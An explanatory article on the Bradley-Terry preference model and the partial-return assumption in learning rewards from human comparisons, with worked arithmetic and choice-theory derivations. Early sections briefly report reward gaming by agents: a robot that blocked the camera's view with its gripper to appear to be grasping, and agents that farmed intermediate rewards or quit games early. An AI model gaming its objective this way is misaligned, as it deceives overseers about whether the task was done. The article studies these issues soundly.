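# The Bradley-Terry model of trajectory preferences and the assumption that people choose by summed reward

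## Pairwise choices, trajectories and rewards

Preference-based reward learning teaches a machine a task by having a person choose between examples of its behaviour. The person watches two short clips of an agent, such as a simulated robot or a program playing a video game, and picks the better one. A learning program collects many such choices and looks for a reward function that would explain them. This function scores each step of behaviour by how good it is, and the agent then trains to collect as much reward as it can. Finding the function requires a formula that links choices to rewards. The usual one descends from a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for taste tests. In this formula, the odds of choosing a clip grow exponentially with the clip's total reward. Researchers disagree about whether people judge behaviour by such a sum, and about how much it matters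 if they do not.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and told them to "select the one in which better things happen". Contractors compared several hundred to several thousand pairs per task. One task used Hopper, a simulated robot with a single jointed leg. The guide for Hopper put movement to the right first and used the height of the robot's centre only to break near-ties, so a clip in which Hopper lurches somewhat to the right beats one in which it bounces high on the spot. Contractors could answer left, right, tie or can't tell, on a screen that *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) illustrates with an Atari game. Answers took three to five seconds on average. The researchers counted a tie as half a vote for each clip and discarded pairs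 marked "can't tell".

### Why designers ask for comparisons

A designer could write the reward function by hand, but many goals, such as a backflip, are easier to recognise than to define. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the researchers spent two hours writing a reward formula for a backflip. It multiplied the backward roll of the robot, Hopper, by a factor that rose with its height and two smaller terms. The robot flipped, but less elegantly than a version trained on about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour to make. This is only one example, and the researchers themselves judged which flip was more elegant. Hand-written rewards have failed in worse ways elsewhere. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists agents that gathered intermediate rewards without ever finishing the task,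 and agents that quit a game early to avoid losing points. Demonstrating the task instead is not possible when the robot has a body that no human can steer.

Scores can tell the learner how much better one clip is than another, but they are hard to keep consistent over hundreds of clips. Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily. They also ran a test without human error, in which the simulator supplied the exact total reward of each clip. On the robot tasks, learning from comparisons still worked much better than learning from these exact scores, probably because the size of the rewards varied so widely. On the Atari games, neither method was consistently better.

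One weakness of comparisons is that a person can judge only what the clip shows. OpenAI describes a robot that was meant to grasp objects but instead learned to hold its gripper between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to be grasping.

### States, actions and returns

A toy task can introduce the few basic terms of reinforcement learning, the training of agents by reward. An agent starts in the bottom left corner of a three-by-three grid, with a goal in the top right corner. It moves one square at a time and loses 1 point with each move. The task ends when it reaches the goal.

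The *state* is the agent's situation, which on this board is the square it occupies. An *action* is a move available there: up, down, left or right. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. "Go right while you can, then up" is a policy, and so is picking a direction at random. The *reward function* gives −1 for each step. The states, actions and reward function, together with the rules by which actions lead to new states, which may involve chance, make up a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

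A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions that the agent passes through, and its *return* is the sum of the rewards along it. The shortest route on the board takes four moves and has a return of −4, while a ten-move route has a return of −10. Designers often apply *discounting*, so that a reward t steps ahead counts γ^t as much as an immediate one, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, the shortest route has a discounted return of −(1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729), or about −3.44. Discounting keeps the sum finite in tasks that never end. Christiano and colleagues trained their simulated robots with γ = 0.995, at which a reward 100 steps away counts about 61 per cent as much as an immediate one.

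The *state value* is the expected return from a state onwards if the agent acts optimally. Without discounting, it is −4 in the starting corner, −2 in the centre, −1 on the squares next to the goal and 0 at the goal.

Someone who compares clips sees only part of a trajectory, called a *segment*. The sum of the rewards in a segment is its *partial return*. Suppose two segments start in the centre and last two moves each. In the first, the agent goes up and then right, and reaches the goal. In the second, it goes left and then down, and ends in the corner where the task began. Both have a partial return of −2, because each move earns a reward of −1 wherever it leads. Yet the state value rises from −2 to 0 in the first segment and falls from −2 to −4 in the second. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) open *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* with a similar pair,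 and suspect that their readers will prefer the segment made up of the best moves. They propose scoring segments by regret, which measures how far the moves fall short of the best available.

The learning program has no access to the −1s. It must infer the rewards from the segments and the person's choices.

### The Bradley-Terry model

A formula for the probability that a person chooses one item over another is a *preference model*. In the Bradley-Terry model each item i has a fixed positive strength p_i, and

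P(i beats j) = p_i / (p_i + p_j).

An item of strength 3 therefore beats an item of strength 1 with probability 3/4. Strengths of 30 and 10 give the same probability because only the ratio matters, so users of the model have to set the scale by convention, e.g. by making all the strengths add up to 1.

Writing each strength as the exponential of a score, p_i = exp(s_i), turns ratios into differences. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(s_i) gives

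P(i beats j) = exp(s_i) / (exp(s_i) + exp(s_j)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j))).

The strengths 3 and 1 correspond to scores of about 1.10 and 0. Adding 5 to both scores multiplies both strengths by exp(5). This factor cancels, so the probability stays at 0.75. A researcher can therefore use any number of choices to estimate the differences between scores, but not their absolute level.

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a probability of 0.75 means odds of 3 to 1. The *log-odds* are the natural logarithm of the odds, about 1.10 in this case. Agresti (1992) writes the model with the log-odds of a choice equal to one score minus the other, so the two scores here differ by about 1.10. The *logistic curve*, which is shaped like a flattened S, converts this difference back into a probability.

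| Score difference | Odds | Probability of choosing the higher-scored item |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 7.4 to 1 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 20 to 1 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 148 to 1 | 0.993 |

The first point of difference raises the probability by 23 percentage points, while going from 4 to 5 adds only about one.

Because each item has a single score, the results for some pairs constrain the results for others. Suppose i beats j at odds of 3 to 1 and j beats k at 2 to 1. The score differences add, so the odds multiply, and i must beat k at 6 to 1, or 86 per cent of the time. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model*, call this property the transitivity of odds and show that the model follows from it.

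*Paired Comparisons* (Bradley, 1982) checks the Bradley-Terry model against 372 judgements from a taste test of four versions of a product. The fitted strengths of versions 1 to 4, scaled to add up to 1, are 0.108, 0.519, 0.229 and 0.143. The model therefore predicts that tasters will choose version 2 over version 1 in 83 per cent of comparisons, and they did so in 112 of 140, or 80 per cent. Nobody compared version 3 with version 4, but the model predicts that tasters would choose version 3 in 62 per cent of such comparisons. Bradley's test of fit gave no reason to doubt the model, but it was not a severe test, because the data covered only five pairs and the model had three adjustable strengths.

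Bradley reports that the model usually fitted data on food and consumer products well. Where it did not, one item often had a characteristic that the others lacked, which seemed to sway judgements involving that item. Pooling judges who disagree causes a second difficulty. In a small example from the 1952 paper, two judges compared roast pork from pigs on three diets. One judge chose the first diet in 1 of its 10 comparisons, and the other chose it in 7 of 10. Their pooled answers showed no significant difference between the diets, although the two judges disagreed markedly.

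### Where the model came from

The study of paired comparisons began in psychology. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Thurstone noted that an observer shown the same two samples of handwriting on different days may prefer a different one each time. He proposed that each sample produces an impression that fluctuates around a typical value, following a normal distribution, and that the observer picks the sample whose impression is higher at the time. In the simplest version, all impressions fluctuate equally and independently. If one sample wins 75 per cent of the time, its typical value is then about 0.95 standard deviations above its rival's.

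Thurstone's model uses the normal curve where Bradley and Terry's uses the logistic. Bradley and Hamilton et al. agree that the two models give very similar results in practice, so a good fit is weak evidence for the logistic curve in particular.

Ernst Zermelo derived the formula p_i / (p_i + p_j), in a paper that most writers date to 1929, to rate chess players in tournaments where not everyone had met everyone else equally often. He looked for the strengths that made the actual results most probable, which is how statisticians still fit the model. His worked example was the New York tournament of 1924. Glickman, in *Introductory note to 1928*, knows of no earlier publication of the model for chess strength, and describes the field as mostly dormant for the next 25 years. Bradley and Terry then arrived at the same formula, without citing Zermelo, while working on how to test tastes, smells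 and colours that no instrument can measure.

The psychologist Roger Shepard published a probabilistic model in 1957 of how people generalise from one stimulus to another. In 1959 another psychologist, Duncan Luce, derived a rule from an axiom about choice. Under his rule, which applies to any number of options, the probability of choosing an option is its strength divided by the total strength of all the options. *LESS is More* (2020) shows how the Luce-Shepard choice rule follows from Luce's rule when strength is an exponential function of reward.

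The most familiar model of this kind is the chess rating system. Elo's *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present* (1978) describes a system that converts the difference between two players' ratings into a probability of winning. The US federation has used it since 1960, and the world federation adopted it in 1970. In the logistic version of the scale, a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one, so a gap of about 191 points gives the stronger player the 0.75 probability of winning used in the earlier example. Christiano and colleagues compare their model to Elo's, with the difference in predicted reward between two clips corresponding to the difference in ratings.

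### Boltzmann-rational choice

Researchers who build systems that learn from people often describe the same rule in terms borrowed from physics. In Ludwig Boltzmann's account of matter at a given temperature, the probability that a system is in a particular state falls exponentially with the energy of that state, and falls more steeply at lower temperatures. If high value takes the place of low energy, the rule describes an agent that picks each option with probability proportional to exp(β × value). Such an agent is *Boltzmann-rational*, and the constant β is its *rationality parameter*. *Evolution of value-based decision-making preferences in the population* (2017) uses the thermodynamic name for β, inverse temperature.

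With two options, the log-odds of a choice equal β times the difference in value. If the options are worth 2 and 1, a chooser with β = 0 picks the better option half the time, one with β = 1 picks it 73 per cent of the time, and one with β = 5 picks it more than 99 per cent of the time. A negative β, which *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) labels anti-rational, favours the worse option. "Rational" is used loosely here, since a Boltzmann-rational person often makes mistakes when the options are close in value and seldom does when they are far apart. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) still treats Boltzmann rationality as the standard model of human decision-making, but proposes letting β vary with how reliable each answer is likely to be.

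Choices alone cannot separate β from the size of the rewards. A person with β = 2 who compares rewards of 1 and 0 behaves exactly like a person with β = 1 who compares rewards of 2 and 0. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) makes the general point that the data identify only the product of β and the rewards. Knox and colleagues therefore set β to 1 in most of their work, so that the learned rewards include the scale.

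For two options with known values, Boltzmann-rational choice and the Bradley-Terry model are the same formula. A clip of a hopping robot has no known value, so Christiano and colleagues assigned it one by summing the predicted rewards of its steps.

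## How summed rewards become a choice probability

In the system Christiano and colleagues built, the policy trains while people compare segments of its behaviour and a neural network fits its reward predictions to their answers. The network must learn a reward for every step from answers about whole segments. The researchers related the rewards to the answers with the *partial-return model*, which is the Bradley-Terry model with each segment's partial return as its score.

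### From single steps to a probability

The reward network takes one step at a time and outputs one number, the predicted reward. On the robot tasks its input is the current observation and action, and on the Atari games it is the four most recent screen images. A robot segment of 1.5 seconds contains 15 to 60 steps, depending on the task, and an Atari segment contains 25. Three steps are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the network makes these predictions for segments A and B:

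| Segment | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1 |
| B | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.3 | 0 |

The two sums, R_A and R_B, take the place of the scores in the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)) = 2.718 / (2.718 + 1) = 0.731.

The exponential of a sum is the product of the exponentials, so each step multiplies the strength of its segment by the exponential of its reward. The steps of A contribute factors of 1.65, 1.22 and 1.35, which multiply to 2.72. A step with a reward of −3 would contribute a factor of 0.05, enough to outweigh several good steps. The order of the factors doesn't change the product, so the model gives the same probability whether the best step of A comes first or last.

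### The loss, ties and "can't tell"

To fit the network, the researchers minimised the *cross-entropy loss*, which is large when the network gave a low probability to the answer that the person chose. For one comparison it is

loss = −[μ_A ln P(A) + μ_B ln P(B)],

where μ_A and μ_B are the shares of the vote that go to each segment. If the person chooses A, then μ_A is 1, μ_B is 0 and the loss is −ln 0.731, or 0.313. If the person chooses B, the loss is −ln 0.269, or 1.313. The total loss adds up these terms over all the comparisons. Minimising it is the same as looking for the rewards that make the person's actual answers most probable.

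A tie counts as half a vote for each segment and has a loss of 0.813 here. The half votes are a convention, since the formula divides all the probability between A and B and leaves none for a tie. Training on a tie moves the two sums closer together, because the loss is smallest, at 0.693, when they are equal. A "can't tell" answer is discarded and has no effect. The distinction mattered in a task with a pendulum that should point upwards. Contractors were instructed to expect many ties, when the pendulum had fallen in both segments, and many "can't tells", when it had swung off the screen. Only the first case is evidence that the two segments have equal reward.

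### How one judgement reaches every step

The network learns by changing its predictions in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Write d for the difference R_A − R_B. If the person chooses A, the loss is

L = −ln P(A) = ln(1 + exp(−d)),

and its derivative is

dL/dd = −exp(−d) / (1 + exp(−d)) = −(1 − P(A)) = −0.269.

Each reward in A is added once in d, and each reward in B is subtracted once, so the derivative of the loss is −0.269 with respect to each reward in A and +0.269 with respect to each reward in B. Gradient descent therefore pushes all three rewards in A up equally, although their predicted values are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, and pushes all three rewards in B down equally. If the learner could set the six rewards directly, one step with a learning rate of 0.1 would raise R_A to 1.08, lower R_B to −0.08 and increase P(A) from 0.731 to 0.762.

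The push is larger when the person's choice is less probable under the model. If the person had chosen B, the push would have been 0.731 in the opposite direction. If A had led by 5 points and the person had chosen it, the push would have been only 0.007.

A single judgement doesn't show which step decided it. The person may have chosen A for its second step alone, and the calculation would be the same. The network can still learn to tell steps apart because it uses one set of weights for all its predictions, so similar steps get similar rewards. Suppose a robot stumbles often in rejected segments and rarely in chosen ones. Over many comparisons, the training updates lower the reward for stumbling steps, while the updates for ordinary steps, which appear equally often in both, mostly cancel.

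This works less well when comparisons are few. Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a navigation robot in simulation with 350 human comparisons. They note that comparisons constrain only how segments rank against one another, which leaves the reward of each step undetermined. They therefore penalised large rewards and sudden changes between neighbouring steps. They also asked people to tick reasons for each choice, such as "safe clearance" or "smoothness".

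Showing people single steps would remove the ambiguity, but Christiano and colleagues tried this on the robot tasks and concluded that they would have needed considerably more comparisons to get the same results. Longer segments gave the network more information per comparison but less per frame. People also needed some time just to understand what was happening in a short segment, whereas for longer ones the time they took grew roughly in line with the length. The researchers chose the shortest segments for which time grew in this way, which were one to two seconds long.

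The steps get equal pushes only because the sum has no discounting. Christiano and colleagues say in a footnote that this could be read as modeling a person who does not care when things happen within the segment, and that explicit discounting would also be reasonable. Knox and colleagues write out the discounted version. With γ = 0.9, the value that Nayak and colleagues used, the sums in the example become 0.923 and 0.067, and P(A) falls to 0.702. The pushes on the steps of A are then 0.298, 0.268 and 0.242, so the earliest step gets the most credit.

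### Corrections to the basic formula

Christiano and colleagues made several changes to this scheme after early experiments showed that they helped. The most important for the formula itself concerns careless answers. In the partial-return model, the probability of a wrong answer shrinks towards zero as the gap between the sums grows. People sometimes press the wrong key however large the gap is. The researchers therefore assumed that 10 per cent of answers are random, with half of those going to each segment:

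P′(A) = 0.9 × P(A) + 0.05 = 0.9 × 0.731 + 0.05 = 0.708.

The correction has little effect in the example, but a large one when someone slips on an easy pair. Suppose A leads by 10 points and the person picks B by mistake. Under the basic formula, this answer has a probability of about 0.00005 and a loss of 10, and it pushes every step with a force of almost 1, the maximum. Under the corrected formula, its probability is just over 0.05, its loss is 3 and its push is less than 0.001, so it leaves the network's predictions almost unchanged.

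The researchers also normalised the rewards before the policy used them. The comparisons determine only the difference between the two sums, so the level of the rewards was arbitrary. The researchers shifted the predictions to an average of zero, then rescaled them to a standard deviation of 1 on the robot tasks and 0.05 on the Atari games so that the policy could train with settings that already worked for ordinary rewards.

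They also trained an *ensemble*, usually of three reward networks. Each network learned from its own random sample of the comparisons, drawn with replacement, so some comparisons appeared twice and others not at all. The system normalised each network's predictions separately before averaging them, so that a network that produced larger numbers would not dominate the average.

The system also used the ensemble to choose which pairs to show people. It drew ten times as many pairs as it needed and selected those on which the networks disagreed most. Disagreement was a crude measure of how informative an answer would be, and on some tasks this method did worse than picking pairs at random.

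### Training on the learned reward

Once the network can score any step, the policy trains on the predicted rewards with ordinary reinforcement learning. The researchers chose algorithms that work with a changing reward, because the network keeps learning while the policy trains. They also kept episodes from ending early when a robot fell over or a game was lost, because an early ending would have given the agent information about the task that did not come from people.

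People need to keep making comparisons as the policy improves. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start, the network was trained only on the kinds of behaviour an untrained policy produces. In the game Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so volleys became very long.

On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons did nearly as well as an agent trained on the true reward. With 1,400 comparisons from a simulated judge, they did slightly better than with the true reward. The researchers suggest that the learned reward was easier to train on because the network assigned some reward to behaviour that usually comes before a high reward. Human answers ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient, depending on the task, although each human result on the robots comes from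 a single run.

The seven Atari games were harder. People made 5,500 comparisons per game. With simulated answers, the agents matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong, caught up slowly on Seaquest and Qbert, and stayed behind on SpaceInvaders and Breakout. Agents trained on human answers usually did about as well as those trained on simulated ones, or slightly worse. On Qbert, the agent trained on human answers never got past the first level, perhaps because short segments of that game are confusing. The method was still cheap for its time. The researchers estimated that 5,000 answers cost about $36 in labour at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing.

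These results show that the method works, but they are weak evidence that people judge by summed reward. The simulated judge always chose the segment with the higher sum of true rewards, so the assumption was built into those runs. The human contractors' instructions also steered them towards judging this way. They were to judge only what they saw in the segment and, in the Atari games, to ignore how the agent had got into its situation.

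People sometimes helped the agent by departing from the true reward. In the driving game Enduro, an agent rarely overtakes another car by chance, so it seldom earns the game's reward. People rewarded any progress towards overtaking, and the agent they trained did better than the one trained on the true reward. On a task with a four-legged robot, training on human answers also worked better than training on simulated ones, apparently because the contractors had instructions to prefer a robot that stood upright.

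### Why the scale of the rewards can replace β

The formula of Christiano and colleagues has no rationality parameter, β. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that leaving β out amounts to setting it to 1. The choice probabilities depend only on the product of β and the rewards. In the example, setting β to 2 raises P(A) from 0.731 to 0.881, and so does doubling all six rewards. Training a network that can output numbers of any size will therefore fit the scale of the rewards to the person's consistency, so a separate β would add nothing. The scale doesn't change which policy is best, since doubling every reward doubles the return of every policy.

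*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses this relationship to set the scale of a simulated judge's reward function. The researchers scaled up the rewards until the average choice probability over all the pairs was 0.9. If every pair had the same reward gap, that gap would be about 2.2 points.

Knox and colleagues describe two cases in a footnote where the equivalence fails. The first is a person who never makes a mistake, because no finite scale gives a probability of exactly 1. The second is a learner that minimises something else along with the cross-entropy loss. For example, Nayak and colleagues used a penalty on large rewards. Doubling the rewards quadruples this penalty, while doubling β does not change it.

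β matters, too, when the learner cannot stretch the rewards freely. Ghosal and colleagues studied small grid worlds in which the learner weighed up 1,000 candidate reward functions after only five answers. They compared a learner that assumed β = 1 with one that first estimated β from a person's answers about known rewards. The estimate helped most when the simulated person made many mistakes. Assuming too high a β did much more harm than assuming too low a one.

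A learner that assumes a high β can all but rule out the true reward function after a single mistake. Suppose the true sums differ by 1 and the person picks the worse segment. The true reward function gives that choice a probability of 0.269 at β = 1, but only 0.007 at β = 5. If the person never makes a mistake, the true reward function remains among the best explanations whatever β the learner assumes.

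Adjusting β cannot replace the 10 per cent correction. Lowering β makes errors more likely at every gap, but their probability still approaches zero as the gap grows. With the correction, the probability of choosing the better segment never rises above 0.95.

### Trajectory queries and demonstrations

The idea of comparing short segments predates 2017. In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012) had an expert compare two short runs that began in the same state. The runs lasted 10 steps in most of their tasks and 300 steps, or a few seconds of riding, in a bicycle simulator. The expert in their experiments was a program with access to a good policy.

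Their model scores a run by its expected distance, in states and actions, from what the expert's policy would have done from the same start, rather than by summed reward. The nearer run is more likely to be chosen. The model converts the difference in distance into a probability using the cumulative normal distribution, as in Thurstone's model, instead of the logistic function. In one respect this score is closer to regret than to partial return, because it measures how far behaviour departs from a standard of good behaviour. But it measures that departure in states and actions, whereas regret measures it in lost reward.

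Christiano and colleagues kept the form of the question but replaced the distance with a sum of rewards. They also let the segments start in different states, because they did not assume that they could reset the agent to any state. They acknowledged that this makes the answers harder to interpret. A segment may look better because the agent acted well in it or because it began in a better position.

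The exponential of a summed reward came from a different line of work, *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward function from demonstrations. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to learn what taxi drivers care about from the routes they take. Their model gives each route a probability of

P(route) = exp(R) / Z,

where R is the sum of the rewards along the route and Z adds up exp(R) over all possible routes. Routes with equal sums are equally likely. The researchers fitted the model to GPS records of 25 drivers around Pittsburgh, which covered more than 100,000 miles. On trips that the model had not seen, its most probable route shared 79 per cent of its distance with the route that the driver took, against 72 per cent for a prediction of the fastest route.

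A demonstration is thus a choice among all trajectories, and a comparison is a choice between two. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* uses the same Boltzmann formula for both and changes only the set of options. If someone can choose only between routes A and B, Z cancels and the partial-return model remains. If there is also a third trajectory, C, whose rewards sum to 1, the probability that someone demonstrates A is 2.718 / (2.718 + 1 + 2.718), or 0.42. The odds of A against B are still 2.7 to 1, as they were without C.

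Comparisons avoid two problems with demonstrations. First, computing the probability of a demonstration requires a sum over every trajectory the person could have produced, while a comparison needs only two terms. Second, a person giving a demonstration isn't really choosing among whole trajectories, because chance also affects what happens. A driver on an icy road, for example, chooses how to steer but not whether the car skids. Ziebart and colleagues handled this with an approximation that assumes chance has little effect on behaviour. Ghosal and colleagues instead model a demonstration as a series of choices between actions, each of which depends on the reward the person can expect afterwards. Comparisons don't have this problem because a person can pick either of two finished segments, however much chance affected them.

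Modeling each action as a separate choice can give different probabilities from modeling a choice between whole trajectories, even when every action has a certain outcome. Ziebart and colleagues describe three equally good routes between two places, two of which share their first stretch of road. Their model compares whole routes and gives each a probability of one third. A model of separate choices at each junction gives one half to the route that branches off at the start and a quarter to each of the other two.

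Whether demonstrations or comparisons reveal more about a reward function depends on how many are available. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested both in small simulated tasks in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*. With five of each, demonstrations narrowed down the possible reward functions more, because each one ranks a trajectory above many alternatives at once. With unlimited numbers of each, comparisons narrowed them down more, because they can also rank two poor trajectories that nobody would demonstrate.

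### The formula in current research

Papers from 2026 still start from the partial-return model. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) describes it as the common way to connect preferences with rewards when the agent learns from a fixed set of recordings. *UBP2* (2026), on choosing informative comparisons, and *PrefO2O* (2026), on carrying preferences over from recorded data to live training, both add up the rewards of the steps and put the sums into the Bradley-Terry formula. Larian and colleagues use a discounted sum and an explicit β.

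Researchers have also applied the formula to judgements that seem less like sums. In *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026), people compare two drives by a self-driving car and choose the one with the more ethically appropriate actions. The method assigns a reward to each moment of a drive and adds up the rewards. A long series of small courtesies can then outweigh one dangerous act, unless the network learns to give that act a very large penalty.

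Some researchers have relaxed the assumption that a step's reward depends on that step alone. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrefMoE*, call the step-by-step network the most common approach, but argue that people often judge a step by what comes before and after it. A burst of speed, for example, may look good on its own but lead to a fall. Their network processes the whole segment before assigning rewards. It blends the outputs of four sub-networks to represent people who judge by different criteria. On average it beat three rival methods in each of three groups of tasks, though no method was best on every task.

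Yuan and colleagues still add up the rewards and put the sums into the same formula, but summing restricts their model much less than it restricts a step-by-step network. In the example, a step-by-step network has to give the second step of A the same reward as any other step with the same observation and action. Their network reads the whole segment, so it can give that observation and action a high reward in one segment and a low one in another. The sum can therefore reflect a judgement of the segment as a whole.

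## Arguments from choice theory for and against the exponential form

The partial-return model assumes that people score a segment by adding up its rewards, and that the odds of choosing a segment grow exponentially with its score. Psychologists and economists have derived the exponential form from several sets of assumptions. Their derivations start with options that already have a value, so they offer little support for the assumption that people sum rewards.

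### Luce's axiom

Under Duncan Luce's 1959 axiom, the ratio between the probabilities of choosing two options doesn't depend on what else is on the menu. If a diner orders fish three times as often as pasta when those are the only dishes, she keeps the same ratio after the kitchen adds soup. Economists call this property the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. Luce proved that choices have this property exactly when they follow his rule, under which the probability of choosing an option is its strength divided by the total strength of all the options on the menu.

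The exponential requires a further assumption, that the odds between two options depend only on the difference in their values. Write ψ(d) for the odds of choosing an option over one that is worth d points less. Suppose A is worth d₁ more than B, and B is worth d₂ more than C. On a menu of all three, the odds of A against C equal the odds of A against B times the odds of B against C, so

ψ(d₁ + d₂) = ψ(d₁) × ψ(d₂).

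If one point of difference gives odds of 3 to 1, two points must give 9 to 1, three points 27 to 1, and half a point √3 to 1. The only increasing functions with this property are exponentials, ψ(d) = exp(βd). In this example β is ln 3, or about 1.10.

Luce's axiom alone also allows strength to be proportional to value, among other relationships. A person whose strengths are proportional to value chooses an option worth 2 over one worth 1 at odds of 2 to 1, but is almost indifferent between options worth 101 and 100. The exponential formula gives the same odds in both cases.

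Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) show in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* that, with enough comparisons from someone who follows Luce's rule, a reward network learns the logarithm of each item's strength, plus an arbitrary constant. They demonstrated this with numbers between −10 and 10 as the items and a simulated person whose strengths formed two humps along that range. A network trained on 32,768 comparisons reproduced both humps. The researchers call Luce's rule a reasonable hypothesis and treat its truth as an empirical question. Their network scored each item as a whole, so the result does not imply that the logarithm of a segment's strength is a sum over its steps.

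### Random errors in perceived value

Luce's axiom constrains choices without explaining why they vary. Thurstone's model supplies a mechanism, in which the person picks whichever option makes the strongest impression at the time. Write the impression of option i as u_i + X_i, where u_i is its value and X_i is a random error. Thurstone's normal errors lead to the normal curve. The logistic curve appears if the errors are independent and follow a *Gumbel distribution*, for which

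P(X ≤ x) = exp(−exp(−x)).

This distribution is lopsided, with large positive errors more common than large negative ones. Its standard deviation is about 1.28.

In *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, Yellott (1977) proves that Gumbel errors produce Luce's rule, with an argument that amounts to a race between alarm clocks. Suppose clock A rings at random three times an hour on average, and clock B once an hour. Clock A rings first with probability 3 / (3 + 1), or 0.75. A Gumbel error is minus the logarithm of the waiting time for a clock that rings once an hour on average. Choosing the largest u_i + X_i is therefore the same as choosing the clock that rings first, where clock i rings at rate exp(u_i). With two options, this gives the Bradley-Terry formula with the values u_i as scores. Each further option adds a clock to the race, so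 the result holds for menus of any size.

Yellott proved that other error distributions, though none of them appealing, give exactly the same logistic curve for pairs as Gumbel errors do. Pairwise comparisons therefore cannot show that people's errors are Gumbel. To reproduce Luce's rule when people also choose among three options, the errors must be Gumbel.

Models with different curves make similar predictions for pairs. Suppose A beats B in 75 per cent of comparisons, and B beats C equally often. The Bradley-Terry model then predicts that A beats C in 90.0 per cent, and Thurstone's model predicts 91.1 per cent. A threshold model that Dawkins proposed in 1969 predicts 87.5 per cent, and Yellott reports that it fitted a great deal of pair data very well. Telling the first two predictions apart would take several thousand comparisons.

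It is also unclear why errors should be Gumbel. The normal distribution arises when many small errors add up, whereas the Gumbel is the limiting distribution of the largest of many random quantities. It would suit a person whose impression of an option came from the strongest of many momentary reactions. Yellott instead argues from how choices ought to behave, without measuring anyone's errors. If someone chooses between one cup of coffee, one cup of tea and one glass of milk, and then between ten identical copies of each, the chance of choosing coffee should presumably stay the same. Among Thurstone-style models with independent errors, only the Gumbel version guarantees this for any number of copies.

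Other kinds of uncertainty break Luce's axiom. In an example from *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, by Silviu Pitis, an agent thinks that option a is worth 2 or 5 with equal probability and that b is worth 0 or 4 with equal probability. It imagines one possible value for each and picks the option with the higher value. Option a wins in three of the four combinations, so the odds are 3 to 1. When the agent can also choose c, which is certainly worth 3, a wins in two combinations, b in one and c in one. The odds of a against b fall to 2 to 1, although neither option has changed.

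### Costly attention

Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (2015), saw no clear economic or psychological reason for Gumbel errors, and derived the formula from the cost of attention instead. Their decision maker starts with beliefs about what each option is worth and can investigate before choosing. Investigation costs λ for each unit by which it reduces her uncertainty, measured by entropy. This is roughly a fixed price per yes-or-no question. She decides what to ask and when to stop, and she makes mistakes because removing all doubt would cost more than it is worth. Her best strategy gives

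P(i) = w_i exp(v_i/λ) / Σ_j w_j exp(v_j/λ),

where v_i is the true value of option i and w_i is the probability that she picks it before learning anything about the case at hand. The cost λ takes the place of 1/β. Doubling all the values has the same effect as halving the cost, because she investigates more carefully when more is at stake.

If she cannot tell the options apart beforehand, the weights are equal and cancel, which leaves the usual formula. Two unfamiliar segments in random positions on a screen come close to this condition, but the first frames may create an expectation, for example if one robot starts on the ground. Suppose segment A is worth 1, segment B is worth 0 and λ is 1. With equal weights, the probability of choosing A is 0.731. With weights of 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B, it falls to 0.405. The partial-return model has no term for such expectations.

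The derivation gives β a meaning that the other arguments lack, because it ties the reliability of choices to the effort of learning about the options. Matějka and McKay acknowledge that the result depends crucially on measuring this effort by entropy. That assumption is demanding for segments, because it means the effort depends only on how much a person learns, however many frames she has to watch to learn it.

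### Axioms for an agent that chooses at random

In *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (July 2026), Pitis asks, as a question of design, when an agent should choose with Boltzmann probabilities. Ordinary expected utility theory values a random choice at the weighted average of its outcomes, so an agent never gains by randomising. To avoid this conflict with Boltzmann choice, Pitis separates chance, such as a car skidding on ice, from the agent's own choices, and applies expected utility only to chance. He also requires the agent to be consistent over time, so that it prefers one plan to another after a given action exactly when it expects that plan to turn out better from there.

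Two further axioms govern the agent's choices:

- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** The odds between two actions depend only on the difference in their values. The probability of choosing an action depends only on how much value the agent would lose if that action disappeared from the menu.
- **Monotonicity.** Better actions are more probable, and improving an action never makes the menu worth less.

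The theorem states that an agent with at least three actions satisfies these requirements if and only if, for some β above zero, it chooses action a with probability proportional to exp(βQ(a)) and values the whole menu at

V = (1/β) ln Σ_a exp(βQ(a)).

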